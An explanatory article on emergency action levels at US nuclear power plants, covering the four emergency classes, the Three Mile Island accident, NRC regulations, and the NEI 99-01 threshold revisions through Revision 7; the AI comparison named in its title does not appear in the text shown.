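# Emergency action levels at US nuclear power plants, and what a similar scheme would require of AI capability measurements

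## The four emergency classes and their origin in the Three Mile Island accident

An emergency action level (EAL) is a threshold, fixed in advance, at which the staff of a nuclear power plant must declare an emergency. It might be a certain reading on a radiation monitor, a minimum water level, or a loss of electrical power that lasts longer than a stated time. Every operating commercial reactor in the United States has a set of EALs written for that plant, and each EAL belongs to one of four emergency classes: Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. The class determines whom the plant calls, which emergency centers it opens, and whether it advises the surrounding counties to shelter or evacuate people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, has required such a scheme since 1980.

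The requirement resulted from the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. The operators of the badly damaged reactor took about three hours to declare a site emergency, and two days later federal and state officials could not agree whether anyone should leave the area.

### Heat after shutdown, and the three barriers

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by dropping neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. The core still produces heat afterward because the fragments of the split atoms, called fission products, are radioactive and release energy as they decay.

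A rough formula, the Way–Wigner approximation, gives the size of this decay heat as a fraction of the power before shutdown:

P/P₀ ≈ 0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the time since shutdown and T is the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a reactor that has run for three months, the formula gives about 6% of its operating power one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.4% after a day. Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was producing roughly 2,700 megawatts of heat when it shut down, so an hour later the core still gave off some 27 megawatts, enough to boil away about ten kilograms of water every second. Operators have to keep replacing or cooling that water for a long time after shutdown.

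Three layers, called fission product barriers, separate the radioactive material from the public. The innermost is the fuel cladding, the thin zirconium alloy tubes that hold the ceramic uranium pellets. The second is the reactor coolant system, which includes the steel vessel that houses the core and the pipes and pumps that circulate water through it under high pressure. The outermost is the containment, a thick, sealed building around the coolant system.

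A severe accident progresses outward through these layers. If the water level in the vessel falls below the top of the fuel, the exposed tubes overheat and burst, and gases such as xenon, krypton and iodine escape into the coolant. At higher temperatures the zirconium reacts with steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat, and eventually the fuel melts. A leak in the coolant system carries the radioactive material into the containment, and a leak from the containment carries it into the air. People downwind receive a dose from the passing cloud and from the air they breathe. Later they can receive more from material that has settled on the ground or entered food, especially milk, which can carry radioactive iodine that collects in the thyroid gland.

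Americans receive about 600 millirem (0.6 rem) of radiation a year, including medical scans. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises protecting the public when the projected dose from the early phase of an accident reaches 1 to 5 rem. It calls these figures protective action guides (PAGs), and the emergency classes depend heavily on them.

This outward movement takes time, and most of it happens where the plant has instruments. A threshold based on the state of the barriers can therefore be crossed well before a monitor outside the fence detects anything. Federal regulations require a plant to base its EALs on conditions and instruments inside the plant, in addition to radiation monitoring on and off the site.

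### What each class means

The NRC's *Emergency Classification* sorts events by their actual or potential consequences and by the response they require. In brief, the definitions are as follows.

| Class | State of the plant | Release of radioactive material | Purpose of declaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Something could reduce the plant's level of safety, or points to a security threat | None that needs action offsite, unless safety systems get worse | Take the first steps of a response, ready the operating staff, handle information in an orderly way |
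| Alert | Safety has dropped substantially or could do so; or a security event threatens staff or damages equipment | Minimal, far below the PAGs | Have emergency staff ready in case things get worse; keep outside authorities informed |
| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have suffered major failures, or probably will; or deliberate damage could disable the equipment behind them | Below the PAGs beyond the site boundary | Staff the response centers, send out monitoring teams, put the people needed for a nearby evacuation at their posts |
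| General Emergency | Substantial core damage has happened or is close, and an uncontrolled release could follow; or staff have lost physical control of the plant to attackers | Probably above the PAGs beyond the site | Start the protective actions already planned for the public; monitor doses continuously |

Only the highest class is meant to trigger evacuation or sheltering, and the lower classes give responders time to prepare. In a Site Area Emergency, for instance, the people who would run an evacuation go to their duty stations while the expected dose outside the plant fence is still too low to justify one. An Unusual Event requires no action by the public. Most events that plants report to the NRC do not reach even that level, and the agency handles them as routine, outside its incident response program.

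These definitions include the word "potential", so a plant with a ruined core and an intact containment belongs in a General Emergency even if nothing has leaked, because a release could still occur. The line between the top two classes also depends on the forecast dose at the site boundary. Either the plant's condition or the expected dose to people can therefore be enough to raise the class.

The classes and their meanings also vary by type of facility. Research reactors use the same four terms, but plants that process nuclear fuel have only two classes, Alert and Site Area Emergency. The NRC defines a Site Area Emergency at a fuel plant to include a possible release big enough to need an off-site response, which at a power reactor would be a General Emergency. A permanently closed reactor may need only the two lowest classes, provided its owner can show that no credible event would cause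 a significant release beyond the site boundary.

### From class to threshold

A shift manager needs something more definite than "major failures of plant functions" to classify an event, so the scheme has two further layers. An initiating condition is an event or plant state whose severity fits one emergency class. An EAL is the measurable form of that condition at a particular plant; the NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) describes it as a "predetermined, site-specific, observable threshold". For a leak in the coolant system, the initiating condition is persistent leakage, and the EAL is a rate in gallons per minute and a duration in minutes. Once the leak exceeds both figures, the plant is in the emergency class for that condition.

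The emergency director, the plant official with authority to declare an emergency, makes this decision. The shift manager usually fills this role at the start of an event because nobody more senior is in the building.

Most American plants build their thresholds from an industry guide, the Nuclear Energy Institute's NEI 99-01. Its sixth revision, *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), accompanies each EAL with the operating modes in which it applies, notes, and an explanation of why the threshold is where it is. The emergency director is asked to consider these as well as the number, since a low water level, for example, has a different meaning at full power than during refueling. Two plants that use the guide should also arrive at the same class for similar events. This is hard to achieve because plants differ in design and instruments, so the guide urges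 each plant to stay as close as it can to the generic wording.

In 1979 there was no common standard of this sort. Plants' emergency plans had categories, but each company largely wrote its own.

### The morning of March 28, 1979

Two inquiries reconstructed the accident in detail. A commission appointed by President Jimmy Carter and led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, reported in October 1979 and supplied the clock times that most later accounts use. A separate investigation, which the NRC hired the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin to lead, reported in January 1980.

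A few seconds after 4:00 a.m., the pumps that fed water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. The steam generators could no longer remove enough heat from the reactor coolant, so its temperature and pressure rose. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, and within eight seconds the reactor shut itself down. All of this was normal. Pressure then fell, and the relief valve should have closed about thirteen seconds into the event, but it stuck open.

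The open valve was now a hole in the plant's second barrier, but the operators did not know it. A light on the control panel had gone out when the valve received the electrical signal to close, and they took this to mean that it had closed. No instrument showed the valve's actual position. Coolant escaped through the valve for two hours and twenty-two minutes.

Other instruments did register the loss:

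- About two minutes in, low pressure in the coolant system automatically started the emergency pumps that inject water into the reactor. The operators soon cut the flow back sharply. They were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the coolant system, and it was rising, so they believed that the system held too much water. In fact steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into the tank.
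- At 4:11 an alarm signaled high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building, where water collects if something is leaking.
- The pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot. The valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, and the operators put the high temperature down to that.
- Soon after 5:00 the big pumps that circulate the coolant began to shake badly, because they were moving a mixture of water and steam. The operators turned off two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which ended the forced flow through the core.
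- By about 6:00, radiation alarms inside the containment gave the first warning that some of the fuel cladding had burst.

At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve in the same line, which stopped the leak. By then a large part of the core was above the water. Strong flow from the emergency pumps did not resume for almost another hour.

Shortly before 7:00, with radiation alarms sounding in several parts of the plant, the shift supervisor and a senior engineer declared a site emergency. Under the company's plan, this category covered any event that threatened an uncontrolled release of radioactivity to the immediate surroundings. At about 7:20, a monitor high in the containment dome read 8 rem per hour. Its lead shielding cut the radiation by a factor of about a hundred, so the staff took the true figure to be around 800 rem per hour. At 7:24, the station manager declared a general emergency,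 the category for events that could have serious radiological consequences for the public.

The state's emergency management agency got its first call at 7:02. The company also telephoned the NRC's regional office near Philadelphia, but it reached an answering service and got through only when the office opened at 7:45. *Nuclear News*, the American Nuclear Society's magazine, reported that state and federal officials criticized the company for giving notice only after nearly four hours. That figure is consistent with the delay in reaching the NRC's regional office, but the state was notified after about three hours. The magazine put the general emergency at about 7:30, while the commission put it at 7:24.

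### Why the declaration came so late

The simplest explanation for why the operators did not declare an emergency sooner is that they did not understand what was wrong and thought they were dealing with an awkward shutdown. More than a hundred alarms went off in the early minutes, the valve light misled them, and their training had taught them to worry about too much water in the system.

The plan made this worse because its two most serious categories depended on a threat to people or the environment outside the plant. To apply them, the shift crew had to work out what was happening to the reactor and then judge where it might lead. The crew misunderstood the reactor's condition for more than two hours.

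The plan's procedures did, however, list some concrete plant conditions for a site emergency. NRC inspectors later concluded that the plant had met one of these, a loss of coolant pressure together with high pressure or a high sump level in the reactor building, well before anyone declared a site emergency. If they were right, a written threshold was not enough. Someone in the control room also had to watch for it and act on it, even when it did not fit the crew's understanding of events.

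It is unclear whether an earlier declaration would have saved the core. It would not have closed the valve, but it might have brought in people who had not already settled on a wrong explanation. The backup valve was closed soon after new staff joined the discussion. Rogovin's group calculated that a substantial part of the fuel would have melted if the leak had gone on for another thirty to sixty minutes. This was too optimistic, because when engineers got a camera into the vessel years later, they found that about half of the core had melted anyway.

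The containment held, and the releases were small. According to ANS, it appeared at the time that water was pumped out of the containment into an auxiliary building, and radioactive gas escaped from there to the air. Investigators later attributed more of the release to leaks in the pipes that draw off coolant for cleaning. The roughly two million people living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem.

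### Friday: an evacuation nobody could agree on

The worst confusion over protecting the public came two days later. On the morning of Friday, March 30, the plant was venting gas from a tank, and a helicopter measured 1,200 millirem per hour directly above the plant's stack. Staff at NRC headquarters had just calculated that a release from a different set of tanks might expose people on the ground to the same dose rate. When they heard the helicopter reading, they took it as confirmation of their estimate, even though it was taken above the stack and not where people lived.

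An NRC official telephoned the state and recommended evacuating people up to ten miles downwind. The state's emergency director warned the counties to get ready, and a county official said on the radio that an evacuation might be coming. The state's radiation experts, who had spoken to the plant, thought the advice was mistaken. Governor Richard Thornburgh called the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who had little more information than he did. Hendrie told the other commissioners that he and Thornburgh were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

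In mid-morning Thornburgh asked people within ten miles to stay indoors. Around half past twelve he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Over the next days, officials considered evacuating a much larger area. Pennsylvania's counties had been asked to plan for five miles, but now had to produce plans for ten and then for twenty, an area with some 650,000 people, thirteen hospitals and a prison. About 144,000 people left, many without waiting for instructions.

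A general emergency had been in force since Wednesday morning, but the category came with no agreed list of actions for the public. Nobody had decided beforehand which plant conditions should require people to stay indoors or leave the county, so on Friday officials had to argue it out by telephone on the basis of one misread number. This was a different failure from Wednesday's, when plant staff were slow to classify the plant's condition.

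### What the inquiries found

Before the accident, off-site emergency planning was nearly optional. States could choose whether to submit their emergency plans to the NRC for approval. The guidelines for these plans did not have the force of law, and Pennsylvania had no approved plan. Federal and state emergency officials considered the approval program ineffective. The utility had to limit releases and notify the agencies named in its plan, after which county and local governments had the main responsibility for protecting people. Around Three Mile Island, the NRC required planning only within two miles of the plant.

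The Kemeny Commission concluded that emergency planning had been a low priority at the NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. It suggested that this was because regulators trusted the reactors' built-in safeguards and did not want to alarm the public. The Commission recommended that emergency plans state clearly what utilities and officials would do at given levels of offsite radiation dose, and that no new plant receive an operating license until the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had approved its state's emergency plan. In December 1979, President Carter gave FEMA the lead in emergency planning outside the plants.

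Rogovin's group was harsher about the NRC as an organization, and it traced the main deficiencies to management more than to hardware. It also described how, after the plant declared a general emergency on Wednesday, technicians took temperature readings from sensors at the top of the core. Some were above 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit, which meant severe damage, but the staff judged them too high to be believable and set them aside.

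That episode is a problem for any scheme of fixed thresholds, because a threshold on core temperature would have tripped at once only if the people in charge had accepted the reading. The NRC responded by linking each class to many different indications, so that a declaration would not depend on one instrument that a tired engineer might distrust.

### The draft guidelines, the 1980 rule and Appendix 1

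In September 1979, before either inquiry had finished, NRC staff issued draft guidelines for emergency action levels (EALs) as NUREG-0610, NUREG being the agency's label for its technical reports. The draft already had the four emergency classes, although it still called the third "site emergency". The agency's current regulatory guide traces the first guidance on EALs to Generic Letter 79-50, a letter from the same year about the dates by which plants had to submit new emergency plans.

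In August 1980 the NRC made the idea law through a new regulation, 10 CFR 50.47. It bars the agency from issuing an initial operating license for a power reactor unless the agency finds reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. To support that finding, a plant's emergency plans must meet sixteen standards. The fourth requires a standard scheme of emergency classes and action levels, based on the plant's systems and radioactive discharges. It also requires state and local plans to rely on the plant's information to determine the minimum first response. This second requirement addresses the problem that arose on Friday, because governments now respond to the plant's declaration without having to diagnose the reactor first.

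The NRC and FEMA put the detail in guidance, jointly publishing the first revision of NUREG-0654 in November 1980. The NRC uses it to judge the plants' emergency plans, and FEMA uses it to judge those of state, local and Tribal governments. Appendix 1 set out the four classes under their present names, listing the actions that the plant and the authorities should take in each and examples of initiating conditions. Each plant then had to turn the examples into readings on its own instruments.

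Appendix 1 also explained why it included the two lower classes, which give early notice of minor events. Such an event could become serious through operator error or a further failure, or it may be the first visible sign of a problem that is already serious, and the Three Mile Island accident fit both descriptions.

The first example listed for an Unusual Event is the emergency cooling system starting up and sending water into the reactor vessel. At Three Mile Island, that happened about two minutes after the accident began. Under the new list, the shift would have had to telephone the state soon after 4:00 a.m., even without knowing why the pumps had started. Other examples would have helped less. One for a Site Area Emergency is a "known" loss of coolant greater than the make-up pumps can replace, but nobody knew about the loss that morning. Examples like this one still require a diagnosis,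 and much of the later work on EALs has gone into rewriting them.

The table shows the appendix's rough estimates of how often one reactor would enter each class and of the largest release for each class, in curies of iodine-131 (a curie is a unit of radioactivity).

| Class | Expected frequency for one reactor | Iodine-131 release, or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Once or twice a year | None needing an offsite response |
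| Alert | Once in 10 to 100 years | Up to 10 curies |
| Site Area Emergency | Once in 100 to 5,000 years | Up to 1,000 curies |
| General Emergency | Less than once in about 5,000 years | More than 1,000 curies |

These were judgments from the risk studies of the 1970s, and nobody could have checked the last row against experience. They do show how the classes were meant to work. Staff would practice using the lowest class every year on real events, while a fleet of a hundred reactors should reach the highest class less than once in fifty years.

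### From Appendix 1 to NEI 99-01

In October 1981 the NRC endorsed NUREG-0654 in Regulatory Guide 1.101, and Appendix 1 became the main standard for reviewing a plant's EALs. Industry bodies then took over the drafting. They wrote successive guides that built on the appendix as plants gained experience with their schemes, and the NRC reviewed and endorsed them.

The first of these, NUMARC/NESP-007, came from the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, an industry group, and the NRC endorsed its second revision in August 1992. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, continued the work as NEI 99-01, and the NRC endorsed Revision 4 in 2003. Revision 5 added the lessons about armed attack in 2008. Revision 6 followed in November 2012, and the NRC endorsed it the next March. All of these documents kept the four classes, but the revisions changed how a plant decides which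 class it is in, including by scoring damage to the three barriers.

Revision 7 dates from September 2024. The NRC published a draft endorsement in March 2025, took comments for thirty days, and announced the final version in *Regulatory Guide* (2025), a Federal Register notice of September 25. Endorsement makes the new revision an acceptable but optional way to meet the regulation. The NRC says a plant may use another method if it can show that the method complies. The law requires every plant to have a standard scheme, but each plant sets out its thresholds in its own emergency plan.

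## How a plant condition becomes an observable threshold

NEI 99-01 provides plants with more ready-made text than the 1980 appendix did. For each initiating condition, it has a model EAL, usually with blanks marked "site-specific", and notes for the engineers who fill them in. A finished scheme is largely this generic text with the plant's own gauges, levels and times added.

### From the class to the gauge

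The pool that holds a plant's used fuel is a simple example. Its water cools the fuel and shields staff from radiation, so losing the water is a major failure of a function that protects the public, which fits the definition of a Site Area Emergency. The model EAL reads "Spent fuel pool level at (site-specific Level 3 description)". At Level 3, water still covers the fuel, but staff should no longer put off adding more. Engineers at each plant replace the bracketed words with a reading on the pool's level gauge. If staff cannot bring the water back up to that reading for 60 minutes, the plant is in a General Emergency.

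This threshold depends on gauges that measure the water level in the pool. In March 2012, after the Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan, the NRC ordered every plant to install them. Each pool needed a main gauge and a backup, with separate power supplies, covering the range from the normal water level down to the top of the fuel racks. The display had to be somewhere staff could reach after a severe event. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) advised plants to adopt the pool EALs once the new gauges were available.

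Each EAL also lists the operating modes in which it applies. A pressurized water reactor has six modes, which run from power operation down to refueling, when workers have loosened the bolts on the vessel head. A seventh covers a reactor with no fuel in it. If a plant loses all its alternating-current (AC) power while it is running, it is in a Site Area Emergency after 15 minutes. The same loss in cold shutdown, with the coolant at or below 200°F, is only an Alert. The class depends on the mode the plant was in when the event began, before the operators or automatic systems responded, so a crew cannot lower the class by shutting the reactor down.

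Notes attached to the EAL tell the crew how to apply it, for example when to start counting a duration. A basis document explains the reasoning behind each threshold. NEI allows it to clarify an EAL but not to change its meaning, so anything that would alter a classification has to go in the EAL or a note. When NRC staff reviewed a draft of Revision 6, they warned that a crew relying on any one of these parts alone might choose the wrong class. Many control rooms display the scheme on a wallboard, which must therefore show the initiating conditions, modes and notes alongside the EALs, while the basis document only has to be within easy reach.

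### Symptoms, barriers and events

NEI 99-01 describes three kinds of EAL. A symptom-based EAL uses a quantity that instruments can measure over a range, such as core temperature, water level or the rate of radioactive release from a stack. Barrier-based EALs also use symptoms, but these show how badly the fuel cladding, coolant system or containment is threatened, and the crew combines them to determine the emergency class. An event-based EAL covers a specific occurrence, such as an earthquake, a toxic gas release or the failure of the automatic reactor shutdown system.

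Symptoms are useful as thresholds because operators can recognize them without knowing their cause. The 1980 appendix used a "known" loss of coolant. For pressurized water reactors, Revision 7 expresses much the same condition as a loss of subcooling, the margin between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point. Operators can determine this from temperature and pressure without finding the leak. The summary of changes in NEI (2024) calls it the fundamental sign that the available pumps cannot keep up with a leak. At Three Mile Island, the coolant lost that margin long before anyone suspected the relief valve.

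Drafters can also make events easier to observe. An earthquake puts a plant in an Unusual Event if the shaking exceeds the "operating basis" level, which the plant is designed to withstand while continuing to run safely. In comments on Revision 6, the NRC staff did not want the declaration to depend mainly on instruments outside the control room or on records that are slow to read. Revision 7 adds a fallback for when the seismic instruments are out of service. It requires the control room staff to feel the shaking and the shift manager or emergency director to confirm the earthquake by whatever means seem appropriate.

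The guide groups initiating conditions into recognition categories, each identified by a letter. "Hot" in the table covers every mode from power operation to hot shutdown.

| Letter | Subject | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Abnormal radiation levels and radioactive discharges | All modes |
| C | Malfunctions during cold shutdown and refueling | Cold shutdown, refueling and defueled |
| E | Dry storage of used fuel | All modes |
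| F | Fission product barriers | Hot |
| H | Hazards, security events and the emergency director's judgment | All modes |
| S | System malfunctions | Hot |

A second letter gives the class (U, A, S or G), and a number completes the code. For example, SU1 is the first system malfunction in the Unusual Event column. Revision 6 also had a category, PD, for permanently closed plants. Revision 7 drops it because the NRC is moving that material into separate guidance.

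### What the instruments must be able to show

According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, an EAL should use objective criteria and observable values, and any number in it should lie within the instrument's calibrated range. It should not use terms such as "off-scale high", because a needle at the end of its dial may mean either a very high value or a broken gauge. Engineers also have to check whether any automatic function of an instrument could distort the reading.

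The guide is less strict about the instruments. They need not meet the standards for safety equipment or have emergency power, although NEI wants them to be reliable and routinely maintained. An EAL may therefore depend on a gauge that stops working when the plant loses its normal electricity supply.

Revision 6 included some thresholds that plants could not reliably measure. One Site Area Emergency for pressurized water reactors depended on the water level in a coolant pipe during shutdown. Plants measure this level with temporary gauges, and at many sites the gauges did not reach low enough or became unreliable near the bottom of their range. Revision 6 told those plants to leave the EAL out and rely on another one. Under Revision 7, the threshold is met when falling water has stopped the flow through the shutdown cooling system for more than 30 minutes. Operators in every control room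 can see a loss of flow. The new threshold is met slightly later in the accident, but NEI says the time between losing the level and losing the flow is very short.

Revision 7 also drops an Alert based on a pressure rise during shutdown, partly because many plants could not accurately read such small changes.

Even a well-chosen instrument can give a misleading reading, so the crew is supposed to act on "valid" indications. Operators can compare a reading with other channels that measure the same thing, check related instruments, or send someone to look, but they have to do this quickly enough to declare an emergency on time. These checks give a crew a better way to settle doubts like those over the core temperatures at Three Mile Island, though they also give a reluctant crew a reason to delay.

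Radiation monitors in the containment show how hard it is to get corroboration right. Revision 6 treated a high enough reading as proof that the coolant system had failed. In drills, operators met scenarios in which damaged fuel had made the coolant highly radioactive but nothing was leaking. The monitors picked up radiation through the pipe walls, so the threshold was met while every other instrument showed an intact system. NEI wanted to remove the threshold, but the NRC staff wanted to keep it. The final version of Revision 7 keeps it and adds a second condition, which is that the water level must also be rising in the containment sump of a boiling water reactor or falling uncontrollably in the pressurizer of a pressurized water reactor.

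The pressurizer condition would have missed the accident at Three Mile Island, where the pressurizer level rose as coolant escaped. The loss-of-subcooling threshold would have covered it, which is a good reason to have several independent ways to reach the same emergency class.

### A full ladder: losing electrical power

The loss of AC power has a threshold in every class. A plant normally gets electricity for its safety equipment from the grid, and it has emergency generators, usually diesels, in case the grid fails. Both feed the emergency buses, the switchboards that supply the safety pumps. Batteries separately provide direct current (DC) for vital instruments and controls. These are the Revision 7 thresholds for a plant in a hot mode:

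| Class | Code | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | SU1 | No offsite AC power available to the emergency buses for 15 minutes or longer |
| Alert | SA1 | Only one AC source available to the emergency buses for 15 minutes or longer |
| Site Area Emergency | SS1 | No AC power from any source for 15 minutes or longer |
| General Emergency | SG1 | No AC power from any source, and an indication of inadequate core cooling |
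| General Emergency | SG6 | No AC power and no vital DC power for 15 minutes or longer |

Suppose a plant with two diesel generators is running at full power when a storm cuts its grid connections. The reactor shuts down and both diesels start. The safety pumps have all the electricity they need, but after 15 minutes without the grid the plant is in an Unusual Event. If one diesel then fails, one more failure would cut off all AC power, and after 15 minutes in that state the plant is in an Alert. If the other diesel also fails, the plant is in a Site Area Emergency after 15 minutes without AC power.

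The durations screen out brief interruptions. The crew can skip lower classes, so if both diesels failed to start, the first declaration would be a Site Area Emergency. The crew declares the highest class that any one EAL supports, so two Alerts at once are still an Alert.

Revision 6 used probabilistic risk assessments from several plants to help decide how serious these steps should be. These assessments estimate how often different chains of failures would damage the core. A long loss of all AC power was a significant contributor at many plants of both main types, and a blackout that outlasted a plant's ability to cope was among the leading contributors to estimated deaths from cancer and other delayed effects. Revision 6 therefore made the loss of all AC power a Site Area Emergency after only 15 minutes, well before the core would normally be in danger, and put its precursors in the two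 lower classes. Risk figures informed these choices but did not determine them, because emergency planning is meant as a further layer of defense however unlikely an accident seems.

Revision 7 changed when a plant without AC power declares a General Emergency, the highest level. Under Revision 6, the crew declared one if there was an indication that it could not adequately remove heat from the core, or if it judged that it was unlikely to restore power to even one emergency bus within a set number of hours. Plants could take that number from their analyses of how long they could cope with a blackout. The second condition let a crew that expected a long blackout declare the emergency before the core overheated, to give state and local officials as much time as possible to protect the public.

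Revision 7 removes the forecast and keeps only the sign of inadequate cooling. NEI made this change because a later regulation, 10 CFR 50.155, requires plants to have ways of handling an extended loss of AC power, so the old coping time no longer marks when the core is in danger. This is reasonable for a plant whose backup equipment works, and it should also prevent some unnecessary evacuations, which can injure people. If the backup equipment fails, however, the change leaves less warning time, because a prediction can come hours before a high core temperature. SG6 covers the worst case, in which the plant has lost its batteries too, and the emergency director can still declare an emergency based on judgment. In the comments they gave NEI in March 2024, the NRC staff did not contest the new wording.

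### What Revision 7 removed

Most of Revision 7's cuts are at the lowest emergency level, Unusual Event, where it removes seven initiating conditions outright. NEI justifies each removal in almost the same way, saying that the safety risk is too low to require an emergency declaration and that the plant can deal with the problem under its ordinary procedures. It also names a higher threshold that the event would meet if it got worse.

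- **Small radioactive releases (AU1).** A release above twice the plant's permitted discharge limit for an hour used to be an Unusual Event. NEI considers this a very minor loss of control. The lowest threshold for a release is now the Alert, set at 1% of the EPA's lower protective action guide.
- **Minor coolant leaks while hot (SU4).** A leak above a set rate for 15 minutes no longer counts. The plant's license conditions already require the crew to isolate the leak or shut down, and the barrier thresholds apply to larger ones.
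- **Minor water loss during cold shutdown (CU1).** The reactor is cool, there is plenty of water to add, and outages bring large numbers of staff to the site around the clock. The first declaration is now an Alert. Where the crew cannot monitor the level and there are signs of a leak, the Alert now comes after 30 minutes, up from 15.

These arguments are sensible for each event individually, but accepting them all makes the lowest class less useful for giving early notice, which was its original purpose. Fewer Unusual Events will also give crews less practice with real declarations. On the other hand, if a plant declares Unusual Events for trivial reasons, its staff and the county may learn to ignore them.

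Revision 7 also lowers three Alerts to Unusual Events. Two concern high radiation or escaped gas that keeps workers away from equipment they need. The third is a reactor that fails to shut down even after operators try from the main controls. An Alert calls in the plant's full emergency organization, and NEI argues that none of these events requires that response by itself. After a failed shutdown, staff can try other methods, such as opening the electrical breakers by hand, and the event moves to a higher class if cooling or a barrier is threatened.

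The change on escaped gas reverses an earlier NRC position. When NRC staff reviewed Revision 6, they wrote that gas blocking access warranted an Alert "regardless of why", though they were willing to exempt some precautionary restrictions. They did not raise the matter in their March 2024 comments.

NEI removed another Alert trigger from the guide because it took too long to assess. Staff had to analyze liquid leaving the plant to see whether the release could give someone a dose above a set level. They would probably have had to collect samples outdoors, take them to a laboratory and wait for results, which could take several hours. NEI says that it vetted the trigger poorly when it wrote Revision 6, and that the work could not fit within the 15 minutes allowed for assessing an emergency. But under Revision 6, the 15 minutes for an EAL of this kind began only when the results were available,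 so a plant could have met the deadline and still have declared an Alert hours after the release began. NEI also argues that a liquid release large enough to matter would require damaged fuel, which would already have triggered another EAL.

### Where the NRC pushed back

NEI had sent the NRC a version with deeper cuts in January 2023. *NEI responses to the NRC staff comments on NEI 99-01, Revision 7* (2024), by David Young, a senior technical adviser at NEI, sets out the staff's objections and the industry's replies. The staff asked for stronger justification for removing the small-release event, the liquid sample and an Unusual Event for lost control room indications. NEI supplied longer explanations, and all three deletions remained.

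The staff had more success with the higher classes. NEI had removed EALs that use radiation monitor readings calculated in advance, because the calculations assume particular weather and a particular mix of radioactive material. It feared that a plant might declare one class from the monitor and a different one minutes later from a proper dose calculation, confusing the counties. When the staff asked for the EALs back, NEI offered to restore them for the top two classes, but the final guide keeps them for Alerts as well. Under the guide, crews should prefer a calculation based on actual conditions if they have one.

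NEI had also proposed dropping the Site Area Emergency for a reactor that operators can neither shut down nor cool properly, arguing that the barrier thresholds already covered it. NEI kept the condition after NRC staff asked for a clearer explanation. NRC staff also got the Unusual Event for hazards that prevent plant workers from driving to the site restored. A tornado strike inside the plant's protected area no longer counts unless it causes a further problem.

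### Who may change a threshold

A plant can change its EALs without NRC approval only if it first evaluates the change under 10 CFR 50.54(q) and finds that it would not make the emergency plan less effective. The NRC expects plants to evaluate changes to the basis document in the same way, because an emergency director may rely on that document during an event.

Many thresholds use values from the plant's emergency operating procedures, which helps because operators already know them. But an engineer who revises a procedure for another reason could unintentionally change an EAL. NEI tells plants to screen such revisions to see whether they need an evaluation.

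Replacing a whole scheme requires an amendment to the plant's license. The operator of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania applied in March 2015 to move to Revision 6 and sent the NRC three supplements, the last in January 2016, before receiving the amendments.

In these reviews the NRC distinguishes a "difference" from the generic guide, which leaves the classification of an event unchanged, from a "deviation", which could alter it. It is not always obvious which of the two a change is. Young (2026), in *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question*, proposed a change for boiling water reactors that will not shut down. Revision 7 treats the core as inadequately cooled if the crew cannot keep the water above a certain level. Young pointed out that enough steam flowing past the exposed fuel can also keep its cladding below 1,500°F, and suggested that the threshold require both the water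 level and the steam flow to be too low. He called this a difference, since the purpose of the EAL is to detect inadequate cooling. However, a plant with low water and sufficient steam would meet the present threshold but not the proposed one. The NRC had not answered when NEI wrote up the question in June 2026.

### The move to Revision 7

NEI had given the NRC a draft of the new guide by May 2021, more than four years before the agency's final endorsement (NEI, 2021). By spring 2024, plants planning to convert to the guide were trying out the proposed EALs with their operators, whose feedback changed the wording of the new shutdown-cooling threshold. Southern Nuclear, which operates plants in Georgia and Alabama, discussed its conversion with the agency before applying, according to the NRC's *Summary of June 5, 2025, Observation Pre-Submittal Meeting held with Southern Nuclear* (2025).

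Young's 2026 proposal is addressed both to plants that have adopted Revision 7 and to those still preparing an application. There appears to be no published count of either group. Because adopting Revision 7 is optional and requires a license amendment, plants are likely to use different revisions for some years. Meanwhile, the same small coolant leak could be an Unusual Event at one plant and a routine repair at another.

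## Thresholds set by projected radiation dose

The thresholds described so far mostly depend on the condition of the plant. Category A of NEI 99-01 also has thresholds based on the radiation dose that people outside the plant would receive. These use the EPA's protective action guides, so a crew declares a General Emergency at about the dose where evacuation starts to make sense. Instruments can't measure a dose before people receive it, so engineers calculate it from the radioactive material leaving the plant and how the air will carry it.

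### What a protective action guide is

The EPA ties each protective action guide (PAG) to a specific action that would reduce or avoid the projected dose. The guide for evacuation or sheltering is a total dose of 1 to 5 rem over four days, and the EPA's *PAG Manual* (2017) advises officials to begin at 1 rem. The total includes radiation from the passing cloud and from material on the ground, plus the dose that inhaled material will continue to deliver inside the body. NEI 99-01 treats this total as the total effective dose equivalent (TEDE), the whole-body measure in NRC regulations.

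The EPA chose the range to prevent acute radiation illness, reduce the risk of later effects such as cancer, and ensure that protective actions do more good than harm. Evacuation can itself cause harm, and the EPA notes that moving 50,000 people carries a statistical risk of injury or death. The guide therefore does not mark a boundary between safe and unsafe doses, or a dose that is acceptable in ordinary life.

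The EPA guide is a good reference point for emergency classes. The EPA set it in advance, and it applies whatever the size or type of release, so officials do not have to decide during an accident how much radiation justifies moving people. The guide is also cautious, since the standard calculations assume that a person stays outdoors for all four days of the dose projection.

### The dose ladder

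NEI 99-01 sets its release thresholds at 1%, 10% and 100% of the lower guide value. The last column compares them with the 600 mrem an average American receives in a year.

| Class | TEDE | Dose to the thyroid | Share of the 1 rem guide | Time for an average American to receive the TEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 10 mrem | 50 mrem | 1% | 6 days |
| Site Area Emergency | 100 mrem | 500 mrem | 10% | 2 months |
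| General Emergency | 1,000 mrem | 5,000 mrem | 100% | 20 months |

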